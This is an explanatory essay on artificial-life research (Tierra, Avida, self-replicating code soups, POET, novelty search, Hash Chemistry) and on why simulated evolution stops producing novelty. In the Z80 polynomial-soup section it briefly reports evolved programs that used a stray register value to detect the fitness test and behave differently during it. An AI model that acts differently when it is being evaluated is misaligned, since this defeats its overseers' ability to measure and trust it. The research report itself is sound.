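Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to set off a burst of new forms inside a computer, like that of the Cambrian period, when dozens of major animal groups appeared. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that selection by a programmer's fitness score can never produce as much novelty as natural selection, because freely evolving organisms will find ways to exploit one another that nobody would think of. He therefore built his simulation, Tierra, without a fitness score.

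Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, held about 60,000 instructions, and each program in it had its own simulated processor. Ray wrote the first program by hand, using 80 instructions that only copied the program into free memory. Random errors turned some copies into mutants. When the soup filled up, the system deleted programs, usually the oldest, to make room.

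Ordinary machine code is too fragile to evolve, because almost any random change stops a program from working. For Tierra, Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions. A jump in this language is followed by a short pattern instead of an exact address, and the system searches outwards through the shared memory for the matching pattern. A program could write only in its own memory, but the search could end in a neighbour's code, which the program would then run as if it were its own.

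This made parasites possible, though Ray had not programmed them or any of the strategies that followed. Some mutants had lost the code for copying but could still reproduce by running a neighbour's. Immune hosts evolved next, followed by parasites that got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites then used the parasites to make copies of themselves and drove the parasites to extinction. Some of the survivors could reproduce only in cooperating groups, which cheats eventually invaded.

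Within a few hours, the programs also became 5.75 times as efficient at copying themselves, Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. They evolved a programmers' trick called unrolling the loop, in which a program does more work on each pass and so spends less time checking whether it has finished. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions, according to the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger.

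Tierra's programs had no sensory inputs and no problems to solve apart from one another, so the closest living comparison is a virus, and they can't usefully be compared with a trained network. Evolution produced a surprisingly rich ecology, but many of the successful programs were simpler than their ancestor. Ray conceded that Tierra was "still falling far short of the Cambrian explosion", and new forms eventually stopped appearing.

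### Avida and the value of small rewards

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, and *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* calls it the most widely used digital system for studying evolution. As in Tierra, organisms are programs that copy themselves, but in Avida they get extra processor time for performing tasks that the experimenter has chosen, which lets them reproduce faster.

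In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to examine an old difficulty for Darwin's theory: how evolution can produce an organ as complicated as the eye. Their stand-in for the eye was a logic function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions.

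Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor, which could reproduce but could not perform any logic function. Eight simpler functions also earned rewards. The simplest doubled an organism's processor time, while EQU multiplied it by 32. Because the rewards multiplied one another, an organism that performed all nine functions got 2^25, or about 33 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

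| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones (36 combinations) | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The third group failed even though its populations tried more designs on average, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. They tried more because their genomes stayed smaller and they reproduced faster. But about 5.6 × 10^70 programs of the ancestor's length are possible, so neither group could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The simpler functions mattered because they were stepping stones, intermediate forms that make a later one reachable. No particular one was essential, since EQU still evolved in at least one population under each of the 36 combinations.

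The researchers traced every mutation in one lineage. EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform one of the simplest functions and cut its fitness by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed their routes to EQU.

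Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature that could build on useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer in biology, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve machine intelligence, because the researchers had supplied the rewards for the simpler features. They could do this because they knew how logic functions build on one another, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the steps to general intelligence.

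For a single pair of bits, a neural network with two hidden nodes and nine adjustable numbers can learn EQU by backpropagation. Evolving EQU in Avida is therefore evidence about how complexity arises, not about how powerful the evolved programs are. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* reports that Avida organisms also evolved a way to count their own steps, as desert ants seem to do to measure distance. This surprised the researchers because they had not designed the experiment to require measuring distance. They planned to look for a more flexible form of counting next.

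### Copying that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) showed that such programs, called self-replicators, can also arise from random code.

Most of their experiments used BFF, a minimal language in which only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions. These instructions move two pointers around the memory, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat sections of code. The researchers began with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the joined code, and split the result back into two programs. Code and data shared the same memory, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The system did not score the programs,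 and their number never changed.

Suppose that a program S happens to copy itself over its partner F. The researchers write this like a chemical reaction:

S + F → 2S

Both copies can then do the same to other partners, so S can spread through the whole soup.

To detect such takeovers automatically, the researchers measured what they call high-order entropy. It is the Shannon entropy of the soup minus the length of the shortest program that could produce the soup, both in bits per byte. The Shannon entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the soup and measuring the result. Random bytes have an entropy of about 8 and don't compress, so the difference is close to 0. A soup full of copies of one program might have an entropy of 5 but compress to almost nothing, so the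 difference is nearly 5.

Self-replicators took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. To test whether the random starting material already contained a replicator, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found only three takeovers. When they added one hand-written replicator at the start, it took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time. Together, these figures suggest that only about 1 or 2% of soups started with a working replicator. Mutation wasn't the main cause either, because takeovers were about as common without it. The researchers concluded that most replicators arose because programs kept rewriting themselves and one another.

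Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose even after billions of executions. None arose in a modified version that allowed a 25-byte replicator either, although a hand-written one often took over once the researchers added it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not yet have a theory that predicts which languages will produce replicators.

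The emergence of self-replicating programs without a hand-written ancestor is important evidence about how life might begin, but programmers could already get past this step by writing the first replicator themselves. The programs that took over could copy themselves and compete for space, so they were at about the same level as the programs in Tierra. Their environment did not reward sensing, remembering or solving problems.

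### Programs that copy themselves and do arithmetic

A team from the same Google research group then gave the programs a problem to solve. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) used the machine code of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor, partly because it has no instruction for multiplying. The 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes, were split among 32 separate niches, which were 128 by 128 grids. The programs in each niche had a different polynomial to calculate. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear, such as 2n, ten were quadratic, such as n² + n, and four were cubic, such as n³ + n² + n.

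Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three values of n between 0 and 15. A program that got all three right always interacted, while one that failed had a 30% chance of interacting. As in the earlier soup, the system joined the two programs, ran them and cut them apart. Passing the test did not copy a program, so one that solved its polynomial but couldn't copy itself would sooner or later be overwritten by one that could.

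Two kinds of replicator appeared, one after the other. The first, called Load–Push, repeatedly loads two bytes and pushes them into its partner's memory. It has no loop, so it needs a chain of these instructions that fills all 32 bytes. This left Load–Push programs no room for arithmetic, and as they replaced programs that could do some, the number of solved polynomials fell.

The later kind uses LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory by repeating itself. An LDIR replicator can be as short as four bytes, which leaves 28 for calculation. It also survives mutation better, since most random changes fall outside the copying code. LDIR programs eventually took over even when the researchers removed the polynomials, but more slowly. This comparison is strong because removing the polynomials also made every program certain to interact, which gave copying more opportunities.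 When the researchers disabled LDIR and its close relatives, leaving only an instruction that copies one byte at a time, the programs evolved an explicit loop around it. This design took over consistently when there were polynomials to solve, but without them it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

The researchers also made long calculations costly. A program that passed the test interacted with probability

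p = 1 − C × k/512

where k is the average number of instructions that it ran during the test, 512 is the maximum, and C is the size of the penalty, normally 0.3. A correct program that never stopped would have p = 0.7, while one that stopped after 55 instructions would have p = 0.97. As C increased, programs used fewer steps, mainly by adding an instruction to halt once they had the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs came to behave differently when the system was testing them. One of the processor's registers always held zero during a real interaction, but during the test it held the value of n, which was zero only one time in sixteen. Some programs used this unintended signal to halt early in the test but continue when there was a partner to copy into. Others used it to skip the copying code in the test, where copying used up steps and produced no offspring.

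Solving the harder polynomials required contact between niches. Normally, 5% of pairings were between programs drawn from the whole population, so a solution that evolved in one niche could reach another. Without these pairings, the niches solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. When half of all pairings crossed niches, they did worse on the harder polynomials than at 5%. Cicala and colleagues then gave each polynomial its own isolated population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as large as a niche. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all among the easiest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

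This resembles the failure in Avida when only EQU earned a reward. In both experiments the score was a deceptive objective, meaning that working directly towards the target led the search away from it or nowhere. The linked niches provided simpler intermediate targets, and evolution found a route between them. The researchers traced which niches had supplied the ancestors of each solution, then used a common route as a curriculum for the whole population. This route went from 2n to n² + n and 2n² + n before it reached the cubics. It worked much better than the sequence a person might choose, which starts with n, n² and n³. Clune hoped that a system that generates its own problems would find better orderings like this one. In this experiment, however, people had written all 32 polynomials, and no new kind of problem appeared.

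Another control experiment is less favourable to artificial life. The researchers replaced evolved copying with a built-in operation that copied one program exactly over another. This freed all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and the success rate rose from about 50–60% to more than 96% on quadratics and from 4–7% to 21–31% on cubics. Populations that had to evolve their own copying reached solutions by more varied routes, but this variety did not make them better at solving the tasks. Built-in copying, as in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, is therefore the better choice if the only goal is to solve the polynomials.

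The best program came from a larger experiment with 64 niches. It calculates n⁶ + n² + n in 32 bytes, including the code to copy itself. Instead of working out each power separately, it starts with n, multiplies a running total by n five times and adds 1 along the way:

n → n² → n³ → n⁴ + 1 → n⁵ + n + 1 → n⁶ + n² + n

Mathematicians call this shortcut Horner's method. The programming is ingenious given the limited space, although the calculation would be easy for a student. A small trained network could pass the same test without the shortcut by memorising the sixteen answers. Comparing these programs with animals is of limited use because they cannot move and can sense only a single number.

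### Looking for food without a reward

Bejjani and colleagues put their agents in a world with land and water and gave them no test. Each agent has its own small neural network. It needs water, energy and biomass, a material that it eats and passes to its children. At each step an agent can rest, turn, move forward, eat, reproduce or, in some experiments, attack. A child inherits a copy of its parent's network with a small random change to the weights. The networks have no memory, so an agent's choice depends only on what it senses at that moment.

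One set of experiments took place on a simulated beach. At first the agents on dry land died of thirst while those in the water multiplied. Some swimmers strayed onto the beach, couldn't find their way back and died, leaving their biomass there. Over time this moved most of the food from the water to the land. Populations without a sense of direction usually starved. In one run the last agent died after about 185,000 steps, while a large store of food lay on the beach.

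Agents with a compass, which told them which of four directions they were facing, found a way to use that store. They walked inland, ate and returned to the water, a behaviour that the researchers call mining. They counted a population as mining if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. The results of the four runs in each condition were:

| World size (cells) | Compass: mined | Compass: died out | Compass: average fall in land biomass when mined | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
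|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 14% | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 58% | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 82% | 0 | 4 |

In larger worlds, populations with a compass mined more reliably and went extinct less often. But when mining did appear in a small world, the agents cleared far more of the beach, presumably because much of a large beach is too far from water for them to reach. The one population that mined without a compass barely met the definition of mining, with a fall of 12%.

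The paper is inconsistent about how world size affects the speed of discovery. According to a sentence in the main text, populations begin mining sooner in smaller worlds, but a larger and more reliable set of runs in the appendix shows the opposite. The researchers ran 64 populations with a compass and 64 without in the 128 × 128 world, and 32 of each in the 512 × 512 world. At any given moment, a population that had not yet begun to mine was about six times as likely to begin in the larger world (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). It was also about 25 times less likely to die out. In the runs shown in the table, the average time to discovery has no clear trend with size, but those averages leave out populations that died before they discovered anything.

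Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world is more reliable only because it behaves like the average of many small ones. They divided the same total area into 4 worlds of 512 × 512, 16 of 256 × 256 or 64 of 128 × 128. With a compass, mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out. So size has an effect of its own. The researchers suggest that a larger population tries more variations, and that a locally successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which preserves alternatives.

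These results are the best evidence so far that ecological simulations improve with scale, though mostly in reliability. Bejjani and colleagues write that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds, yet compass-guided mining appeared even in the smallest. Mining without a compass was rare at every size, and one population managed it in a 256 × 256 world after starting with 8,192 agents instead of the usual 2,048. Making the world bigger has not yet produced anything comparable to the new abilities language models gain with scale.

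The shape of the land also affected the results. In 512 × 512 worlds, all four compass populations learned to mine on an island and on an isthmus, but only three did beside a channel and two around a lake. An agent on the island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while no such simple rule works around the lake or beside the channel. This suggests that successful agents relied on a fixed rule linking direction to their supplies, without any knowledge of the place.

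### Vision and attack

In an ocean world, the researchers compared blind agents with agents that could see the 7 × 7 square of cells around them. The sighted agents evolved to find food by looking for it. In the 512 × 512 version, they spent 26% of their time moving and 53% eating, while blind agents spent 42% moving and 40% eating. The sighted populations were also larger, averaging 16,345 agents compared with 7,323. This advantage grew with the size of the world, from 1.3 times as many agents at 128 × 128 to 2.8 times at 1024 × 1024.

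The evidence for skilled hunting is weaker. An attack killed every agent in the three-by-three square of cells in front of the attacker, which could then eat what they had been carrying. In the 512 × 512 world, sighted agents attacked on 1.5% of their turns and killed 0.75 agents per attack, while blind agents attacked on 4.5% of their turns and killed 0.38 per attack. Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as specialised predation, but the sighted populations were more crowded, which could account for most of the difference in kills per attack. If the 16,345 sighted agents were spread evenly over the 262,144 cells, a randomly aimed attack would kill 0.56 of them on average. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the blind population. Both kinds of agent exceeded these averages by broadly similar ratios.

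The calculation assumes that agents were evenly spaced, which is only approximately true. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where any blow would hit somebody, while sighted agents seemed to avoid one another, so the sighted agents' aim may have been better than the calculation implies. The evidence that selection shaped how often agents attacked is firmer. When the researchers halved the strength of an attack, so that one blow no longer killed, agents attacked much less and spent more time looking for food.

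### How close is this to an animal?

The mining done by the best evolved agents closely resembles one behaviour of the sandhopper, a small crustacean that lives on beaches, though the agents' world is much simpler. The sandhopper goes inland to feed at night and uses the sun or moon as a compass to get back to damp sand. It inherits the right direction for its own shore. A nematode worm with 302 nerve cells can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. The agents can't learn from experience, because each one keeps the weights it was born with and has no memory of what it did a step earlier.

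The agents also compare poorly with trained networks in the difficulty of the tasks they can do. Gradient descent can train a network with 25,000 weights, about the size of an agent's, to read well over 90% of handwritten digits correctly. The comparison is not quite fair, because that network gets thousands of labelled examples, while the agents got no instruction and still found a way to survive. But networks of this size can do considerably more than evolution has so far achieved with them here.

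*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an account from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that Aaron Walsman, who led the study, wants to find out what an environment and its inhabitants need before a given behaviour can emerge. He does not aim to produce a new way to engineer AI in the near term, and the researchers are not offering a substitute for deep learning. The work might eventually provide "virtual lab rats" for experiments on intelligence. The paper itself goes further, suggesting that in the long run ecological pressure in rich environments could be a natural route to increasingly intelligent agents.

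The team is now working on larger worlds that run on several graphics processors at once. Walsman hopes to see behaviour like that of an octopus or a bird, but does not know whether that would take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one. The agents would also need different brains, because mutation in the present system changes the weights of a fixed network and cannot add a memory to it. Without a memory, they cannot learn during their lives the way an octopus does, however large the world is.

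## Why simulated evolution stops producing new things

Simulated evolution has failed to keep producing new things, and the people who most want it to succeed are the most open about this. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) described life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years, and wrote that no program had shown "even a hint" of the same creativity. Geb had passed the activity test, but observers of such worlds saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and little else.

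Recent papers mostly agree that simulated evolution stalls. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity, and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) that most fall short of the innovation seen in biology. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with competing patterns on a grid that sustain lifelike behaviour such as self-replication instead of showing it only briefly. But the paper presents this only as a step towards open-endedness, and it acknowledges that the image-recognition network it uses to judge novelty may be biased towards natural images. Hiroki Sayama, a complexity scientist at Binghamton University, makes the boldest claim, reporting unbounded growth in some of his Hash Chemistry models, though his own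 2026 experiments weaken that claim for the newest model.

A simulated population can keep changing without becoming more complex. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, ran a population of 512 agents twelve times, for 10,000 generations each, while gradually removing every outside score. In seven runs evolution stayed active, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. Yet in all seven the agents' complexity, estimated by how poorly a description of them compressed, levelled off between 140 and 155.

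Researchers have at least five explanations for this. Several could be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

### A world that never changes

Clune thinks simulated evolution stops producing new things because the nonliving environment is usually fixed. On Earth, every solution creates new problems and opportunities. Trees made giraffes possible, gazelles made cheetahs possible, and cheetahs in turn house microbes. In most simulations, the programmer sets the terrain and physics permanently at the start, so the inhabitants have only one another to adapt to. For this reason, he doesn't expect self-play at Go or virtual football to produce poetry.

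The obvious remedy is to evolve the surroundings too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with two-legged robots and obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network controls each robot. A few numbers describe each course, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. A robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and it has solved a course if it reaches the end with at least 230. POET starts with one robot on flat ground and repeats this cycle:

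1. When a robot scores 200 or more, its course may reproduce. POET copies the course and changes some of the numbers slightly.
2. POET tries out the new courses and discards any on which the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It prefers courses unlike those it has already seen. When there are too many, the oldest retire.
3. Each robot practises on its own course. The training method is an evolution strategy that tries 512 altered copies of the network at each step.
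4. At intervals, POET tries the robots on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

When Wang and colleagues switched off the last step, the transfer of robots between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class. One transfer involved a robot that had learned to shuffle along flat ground without fully standing up. POET created a variant of the flat course with small stumps, where a copy of the robot kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright robot back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further practice. The original shuffler reached only 309 with the same amount of practice. About half of the attempts to replace a course's current robot with one from another course succeeded.

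The researchers also trained new robots directly on five courses that POET had invented and solved. The best scores ranged from about 14 to 40. The robots walked up to an obstacle and stopped, because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still. Training on a course that gradually became harder helped with the easier targets but not the hardest, even with as much computing as POET had used.

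POET still eventually stopped producing new challenges. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any robot so far, and that a robot later solved. In the original system, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. They then replaced the handful of numbers that described each course with a small evolving network that can, in principle, generate any landscape. New solvable courses now kept appearing throughout runs of 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. They had also changed how POET measures novelty and accepts transfers, but neither change widened the range of what it produced on the old type of course, so the richer terrain is the most likely reason that new courses kept appearing for longer.

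This is the best evidence that a limited environment can stop evolution and that a richer one only delays the end. Wang and colleagues expect the improved version to stop producing new things too, once it has found every kind of ground that such a robot can physically cross. It will never invent other kinds of challenge, such as a door or a game of chess. Clune wants a generator that can produce any environment, which he calls "Darwin Complete", but he concedes that the space of all environments may be too vast to search.

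POET's robots also never alter the courses they run, whereas trees changed the world that giraffes evolved in. Sharma tried to add this kind of change by letting agents deposit a long-lasting chemical around them. In a control group, agents spent the energy needed to deposit it, but no chemical appeared. After ten runs of 50,000 generations in each group, measured complexity was zero in both, and the agents' behaviour never responded to the chemical. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about worlds whose inhabitants do react to what others have built.

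### Goals that lead the wrong way

The robots that stopped in front of a gap had a deceptive objective. Every small change that might have led to a jump first made them fall, so optimizing the score led them away from the skill they needed. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think this happens with nearly every ambitious goal. Clune borrows their example that nobody could breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that did best on IQ tests.

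Their remedy, novelty search, drops the goal altogether. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes how they tested it on simulated wheeled robots in a maze. Some dead ends in the maze lead close to the exit. If the program rewards robots for finishing near the exit, the population crowds into those dead ends, because the way out requires moving away from the exit first. Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing where others have not:

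novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here the d's are the distances from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. A robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbours at 1, 2 and 3 units, has a novelty of 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, with its nearest neighbours at 10, 12 and 14, has a novelty of 12. The second robot reproduces even if it is further from the exit. Once the population has filled the dead ends, robots can only be new by stopping somewhere else, and eventually some reach the exit.

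Novelty search, which rewards robots for doing something new, found a way out of a maze in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3, no better than choosing parents at random. But novelty search's success depended on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze by removing two of them, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by wandering further into the empty space outside. Rewarding closeness succeeded in 2. Novelty search needs a world small enough that robots run out of dull new things to do, but in a world that small they soon run out of interesting ones too. Stanley and Lehman accept this, and wrote with Soros that such methods are "destined to stop producing anything interesting within days", since there are only so many places to go in a maze and only so many ways to walk.

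Deceptive objectives can't be the main reason that ecological simulations stop producing new things, because Tierra levelled off without an objective. Genesis is a borderline case, because it chooses survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, their success at gathering resources and the stability of their interactions. Deception is still a good reason to distrust the shortcut of selecting directly for intelligence.

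### Running out of possible forms

A robot with a fixed body has a limited range of possible behaviors. One of the conditions Soros and Stanley proposed for open-endedness is that organisms have no upper limit, in principle, on their size and complexity. Hash Chemistry is an attempt to meet that condition with as simple a system as possible.

A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Because the input can be any size, the function can give a score between 0 and 1 to a single particle or to a cluster of any size. With 1,000 types of particle, there are 1,000 possible single particles, 500,500 pairs and about 167 million trios. If the scores are spread evenly, the best single particle will score about 0.999, the best pair about 0.999998, and the best trio probably higher still. Whatever the highest score so far, some larger cluster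 can probably beat it. Sayama calls this jump in the number of possibilities a "cardinality leap".

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the models built on this idea. In the original, clusters of particles drifted in a continuous space, but the model ran very slowly and the clusters stopped growing. A version without space ran much faster, and its clusters grew without apparent limit, but the population lost most of its diversity. In the newest version, each organism is a connected group of filled cells on a grid. The program picks two filled cells at random, scores the groups they belong to and copies the higher-scoring group over the other. Some cells die or mutate in the process. Horiguchi and Sayama report that this version does everything they wanted, including unbounded growth.

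They then ran it for 20,000 steps, ten times as long as before, on grids of several sizes. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, typical organisms settled at two or three cells. New patterns kept appearing, but a population can produce new patterns for a very long time without getting any more elaborate, because with 1,000 types of cell, a three-cell shape has a billion versions.

On grids from 320 to 400 cells wide, at least half of the runs ended quite differently. One organism grew to tens of thousands of cells and took over nearly all the copying. It didn't need a high score. The program chooses contestants by picking cells, so an organism of s cells, in a world with N filled cells, takes part in a share of contests equal to

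1 − (1 − s/N)²

With 10,000 filled cells, an organism of three cells takes part in 0.06% of contests, and one of 5,000 cells takes part in 75%. Large organisms are therefore copied more often, which makes them larger still. On the small grids, the edges cut off part of each copy, which kept organisms from growing large enough to start this cycle. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges to remove the border, a giant organism took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on a grid 200 cells wide.

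Both outcomes occurred in a world with practically endless possible forms, so room for new forms is not enough to keep evolution producing them. The hash function may be part of the problem, because changing one cell gives an organism an unrelated score. A better design is therefore no more likely to be found near a good one than anywhere else. In Avida, by contrast, simple logic functions were useful parts of more complicated ones.

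How contests were scored also mattered. In a separate set of experiments, the program sometimes scored the two contestants jointly, so that A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. Populations explored the most patterns when about 40% of contests were scored this way. When all of them were, no organism was reliably better than another, and the patterns stayed small and simple.

### Rules that stay the same

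The laws of a simulated world usually stay as the programmer wrote them, even when endless forms are available. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) does not count a system as open-ended if the things in it change but its model stays the same, because such variation is too common. Under the paper's definition, an open-ended system must keep changing the model that describes it, or even the concepts in which that model is written. The paper suggests building simulations in languages that can modify themselves.

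Adams and colleagues found that in their rings of a few cells, only rules that depended on both organism and environment kept working as the organisms grew. López-Díaz and colleagues later tested related ideas on networks of 100 switches, where a table determines whether each switch turns on or off based on the states of some of the others. They simulated 1,000 networks at each wiring density for a million steps. A network scored well if it repeatedly settled for a while into long and varied cycles, and scored zero if it stayed in one cycle or produced only noise.

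Random changes to the tables did consistently badly, as the theory predicts. In densely wired networks, rules that applied only when the surrounding switches were in certain states did best, which also fits the theory. But in sparse networks with regular timing, the best results came from a mechanism that occasionally swaps, by chance, between several fixed sets of rules. With uneven wiring and irregular timing, that mechanism scored close to zero. So some structure in the rule changes seems to matter, but no single kind of change was best everywhere. These networks don't reproduce or compete, and their number of switches never changes, so they are at best indirect evidence about evolution.

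The soups of random code are a stronger objection. Their programs constantly rewrote themselves and one another, so the instructions governing each program did depend on the state of the system. Replicators still took over, and they were no more sophisticated than Tierra's.

Sharma now proposes to evolve the physics of the simulated worlds. Worlds with different rates of diffusion, decay and energy supply would reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain. In July 2026 an experiment with 100 such worlds was still in preparation. A related paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), reports that the complex structures in a later version of Genesis affect how agents behave. This is encouraging but doesn't show that complexity keeps growing. Selecting for complexity also brings back an objective, at the level of worlds rather than agents, and a system can score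 higher on complexity without doing anything clever.

### No reward for being clever

The remaining explanation, and the one that matters most for machine intelligence, is that a brain takes resources to build and run, and in most simulated worlds the most efficient way to reproduce doesn't require one. Tierra's programs did better by getting shorter, and the very large entities in Hash Chemistry succeeded through size alone.

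Genesis also penalizes complexity. Each agent's running penalty includes the term 0.005 × L^1.5, where L is the length of its genome. This term is 5 for a genome of 100 units and about 14 for one of 200, so doubling the length nearly triples it. Sharma suspects that fixed physics caused the plateau, but a simpler possibility is that the benefits of longer genomes stopped outweighing the penalty. Lowering the penalty would be an easy way to test this.

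The usual remedy is to make reproduction harder. Soros and Stanley require every organism to meet some non-trivial minimum before it can reproduce, and new organisms to create new ways of meeting it. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley applied this to mazes and the robots that navigate them. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. Both populations kept producing new members, and the mazes became more complex. Stanley and colleagues speculate that after a billion years such a system might contain mazes the size of the solar system, but say it isn't clear whether this would be open-ended in the sense they care about.

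The method has two weaknesses. It doesn't reward a robot for getting better at a maze it has already solved. And a new maze survives only if some existing robot can solve it immediately, so difficulty can only rise gradually. POET was partly an answer to both weaknesses, since its robots keep practising and its courses may start out slightly too hard. But the two systems reward only getting through mazes or over obstacles. To reward intelligence in general, a designer would need a condition that creatures could meet only by being intelligent, which is close to the test for intelligence that Channon thought nobody could write.

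Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence in general either, but Earth had so many habitats that in a few of them the benefits of a better brain outweighed its drawbacks, over and over, for hundreds of millions of years. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because no experiment has yet measured whether the plateau disappears in a simulated world with enough different habitats for this to happen.

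### Could any algorithm do it?

Some theorists think all these remedies are bound to fail. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, prop up a window or serve as a weapon, and the list has no natural end or order. Evolution works by finding such uses. In Kauffman's example, the lungs of some early fish became swim bladders, which control buoyancy, and this made new ways of living possible. A simulation starts with a defined set of possible states, so in their view it can only rearrange what its programmer put in. The biologist Johannes Jaeger adds that organisms build and maintain themselves and so have needs that determine what matters to them, whereas an algorithm works on a problem somebody else has defined.

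López-Díaz and colleagues cite related mathematical work proving that, for certain systems with infinitely many possible states, open-ended evolution requires undecidability, meaning that no single procedure can always answer correctly whether a given adaptation will appear. This limits prediction, but a computer can still run such a system. Similarly, a computer can run a program even though no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop.

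The best reply to Kauffman and Roli is that a programmer doesn't have to list the possible uses of anything in a simulation. Ray never listed "another program's copying code" as a resource, but Tierra's parasites used it. Programs in the arithmetic soup evolved to use a register that happened to hold zero. A simulation needs parts that can interact in more ways than its designer has thought of, and even simple simulations have such parts.

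A simulation also needs only to reach intelligence before it stops producing new things. The biosphere is finite, and it produced human intelligence. A simulation's finite number of states is no obstacle in practice, because even one megabyte of memory has about 10^2,500,000 possible states, far more than any computer could visit.

This reply doesn't answer all of the sceptics' argument. A real screwdriver has weight, hardness, conductivity and countless other properties that might prove useful, while a simulated one has only those that somebody coded. Evolution in a simulated world may therefore run out of new properties to exploit much sooner than in the real one. But the argument is then a claim about how rich a world has to be, which experiments can test, and no longer a proof of impossibility. It also gives little reason to prefer deep learning to artificial life. Trained networks are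 algorithms too, so if no algorithm could be generally intelligent, both routes would fail.

### What more computing power would buy

The five explanations mostly imply that more computing won't keep simulated evolution producing new things. It would be enough, as it was for language models, if small worlds and short runs were the only causes. But a faster computer only reaches the end of a fixed environment or a closed set of forms sooner. It can't change fixed rules, and where the organisms that reproduce with the fewest resources win, it produces more of them. It also does little to overcome a deceptive objective. Given as much computing as POET, direct training still did far worse on the later courses. If Kauffman, Roli and Jaeger are right, no amount of computing will be enough.

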